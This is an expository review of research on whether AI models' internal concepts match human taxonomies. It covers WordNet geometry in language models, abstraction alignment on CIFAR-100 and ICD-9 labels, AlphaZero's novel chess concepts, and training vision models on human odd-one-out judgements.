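They also tried changing the model's output by adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". This typically multiplied the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. On average it hardly changed the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word, although the odds for individual pairs of words could shift by a factor of three or more. They also found that each parent category's vector was nearly perpendicular to the vector from that category to its child throughout the noun and verb hierarchies in Gemma, with similar results for LLaMA-3.

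### The same picture from nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to groups of words that form no sensible hierarchy. An earlier post on the same experiments, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, includes some of the word lists. One set sorted emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. Another had five meaningless categories, the first beginning with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked much like Park and colleagues' plots of animals, and Golechha and colleagues concluded that the geometry shows little about what a model has learned.

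Part of their explanation is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of two random vectors averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by only about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions that is about 0.022, so roughly 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Whitening strengthens the effect by spreading the vectors out.

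Park and colleagues also reported that sibling categories form the corners of a triangle, or of its equivalent in more dimensions. But almost any three points form a triangle, so that finding needs no special explanation either.

High dimensions alone do not explain the angles between parents and children, though. Suppose that a parent and a child have unrelated vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other. The step from the parent to the child then makes an angle of 135 degrees with the parent, not 90. The right angle appears because the parent's list of words contains the child's. Take four words whose vectors are at right angles and equally long, "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "diamond", and represent a category by the average of its words. If the parent category contains all four and the child only the first two, then:

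parent = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

child = (½, ½, 0, 0)

child − parent = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The dot product of the last line with the parent is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0. This calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean, so even an invented hierarchy of nested lists can be expected to contain right angles. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly pointed out that, in the plot of "animal" against "mammal", the mammal words were bound to land in the right corner because they had helped to define both axes.

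### How Park's group replied

In a reply under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a member of Park's group agreed that the first version of the research had lacked sufficient baselines. The group added several to the second version, and the published paper includes them:

| What the researchers compared | Cosine between the parent and the step to the child |
|---|---|
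| WordNet's categories | Near 0 |
| Each child with a randomly chosen parent | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled words, with the lists still nested | Near 0 |
| Shuffled words, with a separate random 70% for each category | About −0.2 |
| WordNet's categories, with a separate random 70% for each | Near 0 |

The random-parent control doesn't rule out the critics' explanation. An unrelated parent fails the test because its vector is nearly at a right angle to the child's, as the 135-degree example shows. The third row supports the critics' main point, since meaningless categories with nested lists also produce right angles.

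The last two rows answer the critics. When each category has its own random sample of words, the child's list no longer fits entirely inside the parent's. The shuffled categories then miss the right angle by much more than chance would explain, but WordNet's categories keep it, probably because words for real mammals have similar vectors, so it matters little which of them are sampled.

Park and colleagues also found that sibling categories such as "bird" and "mammal" had similar vectors, and that the similarity disappeared when they shuffled the words. Nested lists cannot explain the similarity, because neither sibling contains the other. The critics were right that plots of a few categories prove very little, but they were wrong to dismiss the whole match as a product of high dimensions, since WordNet's categories fit Gemma better than shuffled ones do.

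The two groups also disagreed about joy and sadness. The critics had plotted these as if they were at right angles and objected that opposites should point in opposite directions. The other group replied that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. Once both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22, an angle of about 77 degrees. Park's theory would predict this, because joy and sadness are both emotions and should share whatever "emotion" contributes to their vectors. The critics still had a practical concern, because someone who steers a model away from sadness may want it to move towards joy.

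Another reader repeated the nonsense test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random categories again formed corners, but closer to the centre than the animal categories did. Real and meaningless categories may therefore form the same shape but differ in how far apart they are, and a plot without a scale would not show this difference.

### Where the match comes from

Even a match that beats nonsense needs an explanation, and Nava and Wyart found a simple one in ordinary text. They counted how often pairs of nouns occurred within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight, and compared this with how often they would meet by chance:

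score = (observed − expected) ÷ ½(observed + expected)

A pair of words that appears together as often as chance predicts scores 0, and a pair that appears together three times as often scores 1. The average score fell steeply with the number of is-a links between the two words. The fitted curve gives 0.57 for words one link apart, such as "bird" and "animal", and 0.17 for words two links apart, such as "bird" and "fish".

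Nava and Wyart then proved how this pattern shapes word vectors. In their example, a small tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The first principal component of the word vectors, the direction along which they vary most, mainly reflects what all the words share. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

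Broad divisions come first because more words contribute to them. All six words below "organism" help to separate plants from animals, while only two help to separate birds from fish. With the fitted curve, the variation along the direction that separates plants from animals is about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for each of the finer splits.

Nava and Wyart tested this on many sampled trees of 15 words each, using vectors from Gemma and vectors like those from word2vec, an older and much simpler program that learns only from which words occur near each other. Both kinds of vectors followed the predicted order far better than shuffled words did. Vectors that Nava and Wyart built from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues found. A model can therefore show this geometry without any special mechanism for is-a relations.

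The result weakens the match as evidence for WordNet's authority. Lexicographers arranged WordNet by how English speakers use words, and Gemma learned from text that people wrote, much of it in English. Because both reflect the same language, they should agree to some extent even if neither divides the world correctly. The result doesn't show that Gemma lacks the concept of an animal, since knowing where a representation comes from doesn't tell us what the model does with it. People may also learn some of their categories from which words they hear together.

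The agreement also holds only on average. Nava and Wyart's theory leaves out how far each pair of words departs from the curve. WordNet could have put the tomato, or a whole branch of abstract nouns, in an odd place, and the average over thousands of pairs would hardly change.

### Which words the tests left out

Nava and Wyart needed each word to be a single token in Gemma's vocabulary and to have one place in the hierarchy. They found 17,566 single-token nouns. For each WordNet meaning, they then chose the word most closely tied to it, based on WordNet's counts of how often each word has that meaning, and dropped meanings with no clear best word. This left 11,735 word-meaning pairs, or roughly one in seven of the noun meanings in WordNet 3.1.

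The missing words are not a random sample, because the rules excluded names of more than one word, such as "wheeled vehicle", a category the lexicographers had created to keep the hierarchy consistent. Where a category was missing, Nava and Wyart linked the words below it to their nearest surviving ancestor. This may have removed much of what is peculiar to WordNet and left a simpler hierarchy of common words. A match with that hierarchy is weak evidence about the technical levels between "horse" and "animal".

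Park and colleagues' 50-word minimum excluded nearly all of WordNet's narrow categories, but not ambiguous words such as "board". Gemma has only one vector for each of these words, and their method counts the word under every category that any of its meanings belongs to, so "board" helps define both artefacts and groups of people. This probably blurs the categories and makes the match look worse than it is, whereas leaving out ambiguous words is likely to make it look better.

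Researchers who assign each word to one meaning can also choose the wrong one. WordNet numbers each word's meanings. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, the category below "solid" is the second meaning of "food", solid food. Someone who picked the first meaning by mistake would be testing a link that WordNet doesn't contain, and would count the model's disagreement as an error. Comparing the results with a random baseline would not reveal a few such mistakes, because the remaining links would still beat the baseline easily. Other researchers can find these mistakes only if the list of words and their assigned meanings is public.

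### Longer names and the direction of the link

Most names for particular things are longer than one token. Sakata and colleagues extended the search to such names, including "Babe Ruth", and to a model's internal layers as well as its final vocabulary. They estimated a transformation from an item's representation to its parent's using some branches of a hierarchy, then tested it on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

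Across four models, the method found the correct parent 74% to 84% of the time. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the correct answers among parents at the same level, the figure fell below 2%. This control is demanding because a method that could only tell specific categories from general ones would do equally badly on the real and shuffled answers. The edits they used to test whether a model uses these concepts also beat chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, they changed the model's preferred parent as intended 56% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random edits of the same size.

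Only the organisms in this test came from Park and colleagues' data. The other hierarchies covered places, people, organisations and research topics, and were organised in quite different ways. The method could read all of them from the models, so success with one hierarchy doesn't show that a model relies on it more than on others. Edits for research topics worked only 12% to 19% of the time, which suggests the models made less use of what the method found there.

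Sakata and colleagues tested only items that a model had already placed correctly in a multiple-choice quiz. That is reasonable for studying how a model stores knowledge, but it removes most of the cases in which the model's answers differ from the hierarchy, so we cannot tell from the accuracy figures how often they differ.

Another difficulty is that is-a links have a direction. Every owl is a bird, but not every bird is an owl. Nava and Wyart's score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't indicate which of two close words is more general.

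In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) tested whether three families of models that match pictures with text capture which of two concepts is more general. The models' makers used a curved space, intending general concepts to lie near the centre and specific ones farther out. Kim and colleagues paired each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, with the broader class that contains it, and checked whether the specific class lay farther out.

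In the mid-sized version of each model, it did so for between 35% and 61% of the pairs. Those figures mean little by themselves, because even mismatched pairs will often be in the right order if specific classes happen to have longer names and longer names lie farther out. Kim and colleagues therefore re-paired the classes at random 10,000 times and found that the true pairs did no better than chance.

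Kim and colleagues' test would reliably detect only a fairly large advantage, about 13.5 percentage points or more, so these models may still have a weak order that it missed. They also ran the test on an ordinary model without the curved space, and one of three sizes passed their first screen for a positive result. A researcher who tries many models and reports only the one that passes can find a hierarchy by luck.

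### What a fair test needs

A fair random baseline keeps the taxonomy's number of levels, category sizes and nesting of word lists, but assigns the words at random. Even this baseline is easy to beat, because almost any sensible way of grouping words will do better. To show that a model's concepts fit WordNet in particular, researchers also need to compare WordNet with a rival taxonomy that people could reasonably use.

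Park and colleagues accidentally came close to comparing two taxonomies. For their plots of animals, they found WordNet's subcategories, such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", "not the most intuitive", so they asked ChatGPT-4 for lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects instead, and checked the lists by hand. The predicted geometry appeared for these categories as well as for WordNet's, although the two taxonomies disagree about what comes directly below "animal". They did not test which taxonomy fitted better.

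A direct comparison would score both taxonomies on the same words. A researcher could estimate one vector for "fruit" from part of a botanist's list and another from part of a cook's, then see which better predicts the words held back. Both might do well, because a space with 2,048 dimensions has room for one direction that separates the seed-bearing parts of plants from the rest and another that separates dessert foods from dinner foods. If both directions exist, the researcher would still not know which the model uses when asked what a tomato is. Editing each direction in turn and asking again, as Sakata and colleagues did with places, would be a better way to find out.

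Comparing WordNet with *Roget's Thesaurus*, which groups words by topic, would be a harder test for WordNet. Words on the same topic, such as "bank" and "invest", often occur together. If Gemma's geometry comes mainly from which words occur together, as Nava and Wyart argue, *Roget's* may fit it better than WordNet does.

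## When a model and a taxonomy disagree, which one is wrong?

The model or the taxonomy can be wrong, and so can the pictures or labels in the test. The model may occasionally have a sound category that people lack. All these cases can produce the same mismatch score, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell them apart. Boggust and colleagues' method, abstraction alignment, helps by showing where in a taxonomy the disagreements fall.

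### One output, two verdicts

Abstraction alignment adds up a model's probabilities from a taxonomy's most specific categories (its leaves) towards its root, and measures how much of the uncertainty (entropy) disappears at each level.

One picture in Boggust and colleagues' study left an image model split roughly 60/20/20 between shark, whale and dolphin. Their reference taxonomy puts sharks under fish, and whales and dolphins under aquatic mammals. If the shark has the 0.6, the uncertainty at the leaves is

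−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits

How much remains one level up depends on the grouping:

| Grouping | Values one level up | Uncertainty left | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Fish 0.6, aquatic mammals 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 29% |
| Large sea animals | Large sea animals 1.0 | 0 bits | 100% |

The same output looks mostly misaligned under the first grouping and fully aligned under the second. Under the biological grouping, the score also depends on which animal the model gives the highest probability. If the model gave the whale 0.6 and the shark 0.2, aquatic mammals would total 0.8, and only 0.72 bits would remain.

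Boggust and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. Gills and blowholes hardly show at that size, so a model trained only on these images could easily learn that sharks and whales are alike. They suggest training on better images if the model needs to reflect biology, and writing a new taxonomy based on appearance if it doesn't.

The second remedy needs care, because a model can never fail if researchers redraw the taxonomy to match it whenever the two differ. They need a reason for the new grouping that doesn't come from the model. For example, "large sea animals" would be a useful category for a ship's lookout who wants to avoid hitting anything big, but not for a lifeguard, who has to clear the water for a shark but not for a dolphin.

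### Three kinds of mismatch in one collection

Boggust and colleagues trained a small neural network on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures divided into 100 classes within 20 broader groups. The network classified 67.7% of the test pictures correctly. In nearly half of its decisions, it was confident in one class or, a level up, in one group. Those decisions included only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter of its decisions, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated categories, and those decisions included half of its mistakes.

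From these figures, the network gave a wrong answer about one time in eight in the first case and two times in three in the second. Scattered probability is a good warning that an answer may be wrong, but it is weaker evidence about the taxonomy, because the first case includes pictures for which the network gave nearly all its probability to a single class, and any taxonomy would account for those equally well.

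For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, merging the five classes into "people" removed 74% of the network's uncertainty. An arbitrary grouping would remove far less, because two classes picked at random share a group only 4% of the time.

Other groups accounted for much less, for different reasons. CIFAR-100 has exactly five classes in every group, so it has to split vehicles in two. Buses and trains are in "vehicles 1", while streetcars are in "vehicles 2" with rockets and lawn mowers. A model that splits its probability between bus and streetcar therefore counts as misaligned, even though the taxonomy is at fault.

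"Medium mammals" is a more sensible group, but it depends on size, and a small picture gives little information about how big an animal is. A fox photographed close up can fill the frame just as an elephant does.

The network seems to be wrong when it splits its probability between an elephant and a mushroom. Boggust and colleagues suggest that it may have grouped them because both are grey. Colour helps tell some things apart, but a model that relies on it this heavily will probably fail on a brown mushroom.

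### When the labels are wrong

Boggust and colleagues also used their method to check the labels in a dataset, MIMIC-III, without involving a model. The dataset contains clinical notes from a large hospital. Medical coders had labelled each patient's stay with codes from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), and researchers use the dataset to train models that assign these codes automatically. Boggust and colleagues took the codes for 3,372 stays and added them up through ICD-9's hierarchy of 21,116 categories. They showed the results to four experts, two of them medical coders with decades of experience and two who oversee the codes' use at national health organisations.

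Much of what the experts saw made sense to them. For example, codes for hormonal and metabolic diseases often appeared with high blood pressure, which people with diabetes tend to develop. But the experts disagreed about the small number of codes for pregnancy and childbirth. One coder thought this was natural for a large hospital, while the two managers worried that a model trained on the collection would do badly in a maternity clinic.

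The experts were most concerned by how often "other" and "unspecified" codes appeared, and one called so many unspecified codes "a no, no". ICD-9 has many of these residual categories. A coder may have to use one when the hospital cannot find out exactly what a patient has, but the experts said that good coders often go back to the doctor and ask.

Boggust and colleagues give no count of these codes, and their two printed examples are weaker than they look because both include specific diagnoses. "Other metabolic and immunity diseases" is the heading for codes 270 to 279, which include gout. "Other and unspecified anemias" includes anaemia from sudden blood loss. Because the method adds specific codes to the headings above them, a patient diagnosed with gout counts towards "other". The experts may well be right about the coding, but a proper check would count only the codes that are themselves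 unspecified.

If they are right, a model could read a note correctly, name the exact type of anaemia, and be marked wrong because the coder had written "unspecified". A model trained on these labels could also learn to choose the vague code, and would then score well. The problem comes partly from the coders and partly from ICD-9, which had so many catch-all codes. The World Health Organization made the next edition more specific.

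The experts' standard also serves a purpose. The coder who objected to the unspecified codes explained that insurers are more likely to pay more detailed claims. Precise codes also help doctors, but a payment rule is not evidence about where one disease ends and another begins.

### Disagreements about names and levels

Sometimes the model and the taxonomy hardly disagree. In another of Boggust and colleagues' tests, an older language model had to complete a sentence about someone's occupation. The expected answer was "composer", but the model gave "photographer" a higher probability, which an ordinary test would have marked wrong. The researchers added up the model's probabilities in WordNet's hierarchy and found that its candidate answers were all kinds of artist. The model had the right general category, but its answer was too specific. One of the language model experts who tried the method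 suggested having a model give the most specific category in which it has enough confidence, which here would have been "artist".

Ghamlouch and Alam (2026), in *ReLTEx*, ran into a similar problem when they asked language models to extend taxonomies. They hid a fifth of the categories and tested whether the models could propose them again. An exact comparison of names would have counted a good synonym as a failure, so they added a measure that accepts a proposal if the cosine similarity between its representation and that of the hidden name is at least 0.85. They also gave partial credit to a model that put the right category in a slightly different place. These measures still give no credit for a sensible category that the taxonomy never contained. Ghamlouch and Alam also had people judge the proposals.

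One of Ghamlouch and Alam's examples comes from Schema.org, a vocabulary that website owners use to describe their pages. It puts "Answer" under "Comment", and "Comment" under "CreativeWork". Ghamlouch and Alam trained a program to reject "Answer" placed directly under "CreativeWork", which is reasonable for keeping the levels in order. But if an answer is a comment and a comment is a creative work, then an answer is a creative work. A model that outputs this conclusion skips a level, but the conclusion is true by Schema.org's own standards.

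### What abstraction alignment misses

The method relies on uncertainty, so it reveals little when a model is confident. If a model gives "shark" a probability of 1, the entropy is 0 at every level, whether the model groups sharks with trout, dolphins or submarines. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this limit for answers that are confident and correct, and suggest looking for the groupings in the model's representations instead. The limit matters more as models improve, because fewer of their answers will be uncertain.

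The method also assumes that when a model splits its probability between categories, it represents them as similar. Boggust and colleagues point out that the split may instead occur because a picture contains several objects. A photograph of a man beside a motorcycle could divide a model's probability between two groups, even though the model can tell men from vehicles. The researchers expect such cases to matter less over many pictures, which is reasonable if most of the pictures show one thing.

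Boggust and colleagues list further limits of taxonomies. WordNet leaves out many towns, so a model can give a correct location that is missing from the hierarchy. Doctors with different training may organise diseases differently, so a model that agrees with one official scheme may still disagree with some doctors. A strict hierarchy also makes a wolf as much a member of its category as a schnauzer, and it favours knowledge that people can easily write down. The two expert studies involved only seven experts, who were able to use the method to find things worth investigating. Because they did not compare the method with others, Boggust and colleagues do not show that it finds more than other methods would.

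### Can a model have a sound category that people lack?

Chess is a good test case because the result of a game tests an idea independently of anyone's taxonomy. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's representations contained many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. It could not have copied them from people, so this is unusually good evidence that the concepts are useful.

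Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the same program for concepts that people did not have:

1. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took its preferred continuation and some worse ones, and looked for a direction *v* in its representations that separated them. At each step, the preferred continuation had to score at least as high as the worse ones: *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the representations of the two positions. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose one that used few of the numbers in the representation.
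2. They tested whether each concept could be taught. As a pupil they used an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's moves in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They compared how well each remaining direction could be rebuilt from positions in AlphaZero's games and from positions in human games. They dropped another 27.1% because AlphaZero's games did not give a consistently better match.

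Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived. The researchers then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
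|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. This apparently pointless detour weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange, and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced.

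The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because these players look for unusual ideas all the time. They ruled out a similar explanation for the AI pupil by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

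The new concepts are also hard to describe. The grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. But if the grandmasters learned something that carries over from one puzzle to the next, the puzzles must share something, even if no one can name it.

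An unfamiliar representation is not always a better one. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, were right up to 85% of the time in its early layers but only 50% to 65% of the time in a late one. The program's play drops to near amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions but keeps the same rules for moving them and the same strategic ideas. This suggests that the program had not moved beyond human ideas, even though the probes found them less reliably in the late layer.

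The probes also did worse on Chess960. The best kind, trained on ordinary chess, lost between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the program relies on memorised patterns. The fall in playing strength supports this better than the probe results do, because a probe trained on ordinary positions might fail on unusual ones even if the program understood them.

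### Concepts missing from the list

A set of categories can also be wrong because it lacks a concept. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose detecting a missing concept from how the known ones relate to each other. They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the two poles. Moving towards one pole should mean moving away from the other, yet a diver descending into the ocean gets closer to both. The distances make sense again once the person has the concept of depth.

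To look for such cases in a model, Parisini and colleagues take two human concepts, A and B, and a pattern C that a program has found in the model's representations without using human labels. They measure the similarity of each pair on a scale from −1 to 1. The three are "frustrated" if

sign of sim(A, B) ≠ sign of [sim(A, C) × sim(B, C)]

Suppose that in news headlines, positive and negative feeling have a similarity of −0.5, and strength of feeling has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with them. The product of 0.6 and 0.7 is positive, while −0.5 is negative, so the three are frustrated. The size of that product, 0.42, measures how strongly they are frustrated.

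Parisini and colleagues found that ordinary similarity between directions did not reliably detect this in their tests. They therefore gave more weight to directions that change a separate classifier's answer to the task, particularly where that classifier is unsure.

Six hundred simulations varied how a hidden concept related to the known ones. Models that could use only the known concepts were less accurate when the hidden concept was frustrating than when it reinforced the known ones. Unrestricted models did about equally well in both conditions, so the task itself was no harder.

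Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in headlines and telling gulls from terns. For sarcasm, they first gave a model only positive and negative feeling. When they added strength of feeling, the frustration between the first two concepts fell. The same happened with three visible features of the birds. The evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers had also picked the third concept in advance because it fitted the pattern. They showed that their measure responds to a gap they had created, but they have not yet shown that it can find an unknown one.

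They call frustration a "contradiction", which is too strong. A headline can be intensely positive or intensely negative, so intensity can accompany opposite feelings. A high score is better understood as a hint that the list may lack something. The missing item might not be a good concept. If most of the gull photographs showed harbours, a model might use the harbour to recognise gulls, but adding "harbour" to the list would not teach anyone about birds.

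### Telling the cases apart

Researchers should not assume that a mismatch is the model's mistake, since the panel that reviewed a strong ImageNet model's apparent mistakes found that many of them were not clear mistakes. Several checks can help to find the cause:

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give people the same blurred picture or incomplete note | They make the same mistake | The input lacks the information |
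| Ask experts to judge individual cases without seeing the label | They agree with the model | The label is wrong |
| Find out why the taxonomy has the category | It only satisfies a rule, such as five classes per group | The taxonomy is wrong |
| Accept synonyms and broader categories | The mismatch disappears | The two differ only in name or level |
| Change something irrelevant, such as the colour of a mushroom | The model's answer changes | The model relies on a poor cue |
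| Test the model's grouping on new cases and in changed conditions | It still predicts well, and people can learn to use it | The model may have a sound category that people lack |

The last check is the most demanding, and it should be, because few of a model's many odd groupings are discoveries. It is also easier to carry out in chess than in other fields. A doctor testing a new grouping of patients would have to wait and see whether those in the same group responded alike to treatment. Neither the model's confidence nor ICD-9 can replace that test of whether the patients form a natural kind.

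A mismatch can have more than one cause. If a model still confuses sharks with dolphins in sharp photographs, the small pictures were not the only problem. A researcher could cover the fins to test whether the model relies on them. If it does, the similarity is real, since both animals have a fin on the back, but the lifeguard still can't use it.

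## Can people's own judgements replace a written taxonomy?

People's judgements can replace the links in a written taxonomy, but someone still has to decide what those people judge. Researchers have either pooled answers from thousands of people about which things are alike, or inferred which concepts one person is using from that person's behaviour.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish. They don't have to name a category or say which of two categories is more general. The third object can change which two seem most alike. People will probably pair a penguin with a sparrow if the third object is a hammer, but if a seal replaces the hammer, some will pair the penguin with the seal.

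Much of this research uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects with photographs of each. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019), in *THINGS*, describe how they chose the objects:

1. They started with about 40,000 American English words that people had rated for concreteness, and kept 8,671 nouns with high ratings. They then removed many by hand, including places, extinct animals and objects that viewers can identify only by reading text. This left 3,397.
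2. Raters matched each noun to its meanings in WordNet, with ImageNet pictures as a guide. They separated the animal "bat" from the sports bat and merged "couch" with "sofa", which left 3,228 objects.
3. Workers on Mechanical Turk named a picture of each object. The researchers dropped 1,374 objects, 706 of them because workers used a more general word, such as "bird" for a blue jay.

WordNet therefore supplied the meanings, but its hierarchy played no part in choosing the objects. The naming step also made up for a gap in WordNet, which doesn't mark the level at which people usually name things.

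In the first step, the researchers also removed words for people's roles, such as "doctor", and for ethnic or cultural groups. THINGS therefore avoids most of the trouble in ImageNet's person subtree, but judgements about its objects can't show whether pooling works for disputed categories of people.

Hebart and colleagues compared WordNet's hierarchy with the broader categories that workers chose for the objects, and the two often differed. Workers put 28 objects under "container", for example, while WordNet put 139 there, and only 23 were in both groups. The researchers then used word vectors to check how closely related the objects in each category were, compared with objects outside it. The workers' categories did slightly better than WordNet's (0.23 against 0.19). The researchers had worried that workers would make factual mistakes, such as calling a peanut a nut when it is a legume,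 though a peanut may count as a nut in cooking.

### Millions of answers

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out judgements from 12,340 Mechanical Turk workers. Of these workers, 6,619 were women and 4,400 were men, and the average age of those who gave their age was about 37, according to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*.

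The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so even 4.70 million answers cover less than half a percent of them. To predict the rest, Hebart and colleagues fitted a statistical model that describes each object with 66 numbers. Each number shows how strongly the object has some property, such as being colourful or related to animals. The similarity *s* of two objects is the dot product of their numbers, and the chance that people will pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving out *k*, is

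exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ÷ [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)]

Suppose the fox and the cat have a similarity of 3, and the starfish has a similarity of 1 to each. The formula then gives a 79% chance that someone will pick the starfish.

The fitted model correctly predicted 64% of the answers not used to fit it, compared with 33% for guessing. Hebart and colleagues estimated that a model predicting the same answer for everyone could get at most about 68% right, because people disagree.

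### Training models on the crowd's answers

Google DeepMind has used these judgements to retrain vision models. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) argues that vision models are good at fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, but poor at broad ones. One model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that, given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most vision models pick the cat as the odd one out.

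THINGS has too few pictures to retrain a large model directly. Lampinen and Greff explain that the model would fit those pictures too closely and lose many of its earlier skills. The team therefore worked in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a model that learned from pictures paired with text, and left it unchanged except for a final adjustment. If *x* is the model's representation of a picture, the new one is *Wx* + *b*. They chose *W* and *b* so that the model's answers matched people's, including how divided people were. Its accuracy on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%, close to the 67% ceiling they used. This model became the "teacher".
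2. The team used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures into clusters. They drew 10 million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's answers.
3. They retrained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's answers, with a penalty for changing too much of what they had already learned.

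Retraining with a teacher adjusted to people's judgements raised the THINGS score of ViT-B, an ordinary image classifier, from 35%, barely better than guessing, to 60%. About half of that gain came from what SigLIP had already learned, since ViT-B still reached 47% when the team retrained it with the unadjusted teacher. For DINOv2, the unadjusted teacher lowered the score slightly, while the adjusted one raised it from 51% to 62%.

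The team also collected new judgements from 473 people fluent in English, in a dataset called Levels. Its questions vary in how closely related the three pictures are:

| Pictures in each set | Students before | Students after | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70% to over 90% | Up to 93% | 89% |

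In the first row, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. The answer key was the most common answer among five people, which favours a model trained to predict the crowd, as with the tomatoes earlier. The higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that the models understood the objects better than people.

The gains on other tasks are better evidence that the new groupings are useful. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the models could learn to classify pictures from one labelled example per class. Retraining helped in 32 of 40 model and dataset pairs, and it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of pictures that models tend to get wrong. A grouping that helps a model learn a new category from one example does part of what Boyd expected of natural kinds.

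This work still relied on WordNet. The pictures came from ImageNet, so they reflected its makers' selection of animals and objects, although the clusters did not depend on ImageNet's labels. For Levels, the team sampled from 717 broad WordNet categories so that people wouldn't see too many dogs. The team also used WordNet's hierarchy to check the result. After retraining, pictures from the same everyday category had moved closer together, and pictures from different broad categories had moved apart. This suggests the crowd and WordNet agree on many broad divisions, at least for the levels the researchers selected.

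### Different routes to the same answer

A model and a person can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied the reasons behind the choices of VGG-16, an older image classifier. They computed its choices for 20 million sets of THINGS pictures and fitted the same kind of model to those choices and to people's. Two raters then judged what each resulting property was about. Most of the properties behind people's choices concerned meaning, such as being related to food, while those behind VGG-16's choices were more often visual, such as being round or green, or a mixture of visual and meaning-based. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

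E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to teach models the reasons for people's choices as well as the choices themselves. For each set of three, they removed the 66 properties one at a time from the fitted model to find the one whose removal most changed the predicted choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that property. After training on these explanations, three Qwen3-VL models agreed with people 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 52% to 55% when they only reasoned step by step. The researchers say that the models learn why people choose as they do, but that goes too far, because nobody asked the people for their reasons, and the most influential property in a statistical model is at best a guess at them.

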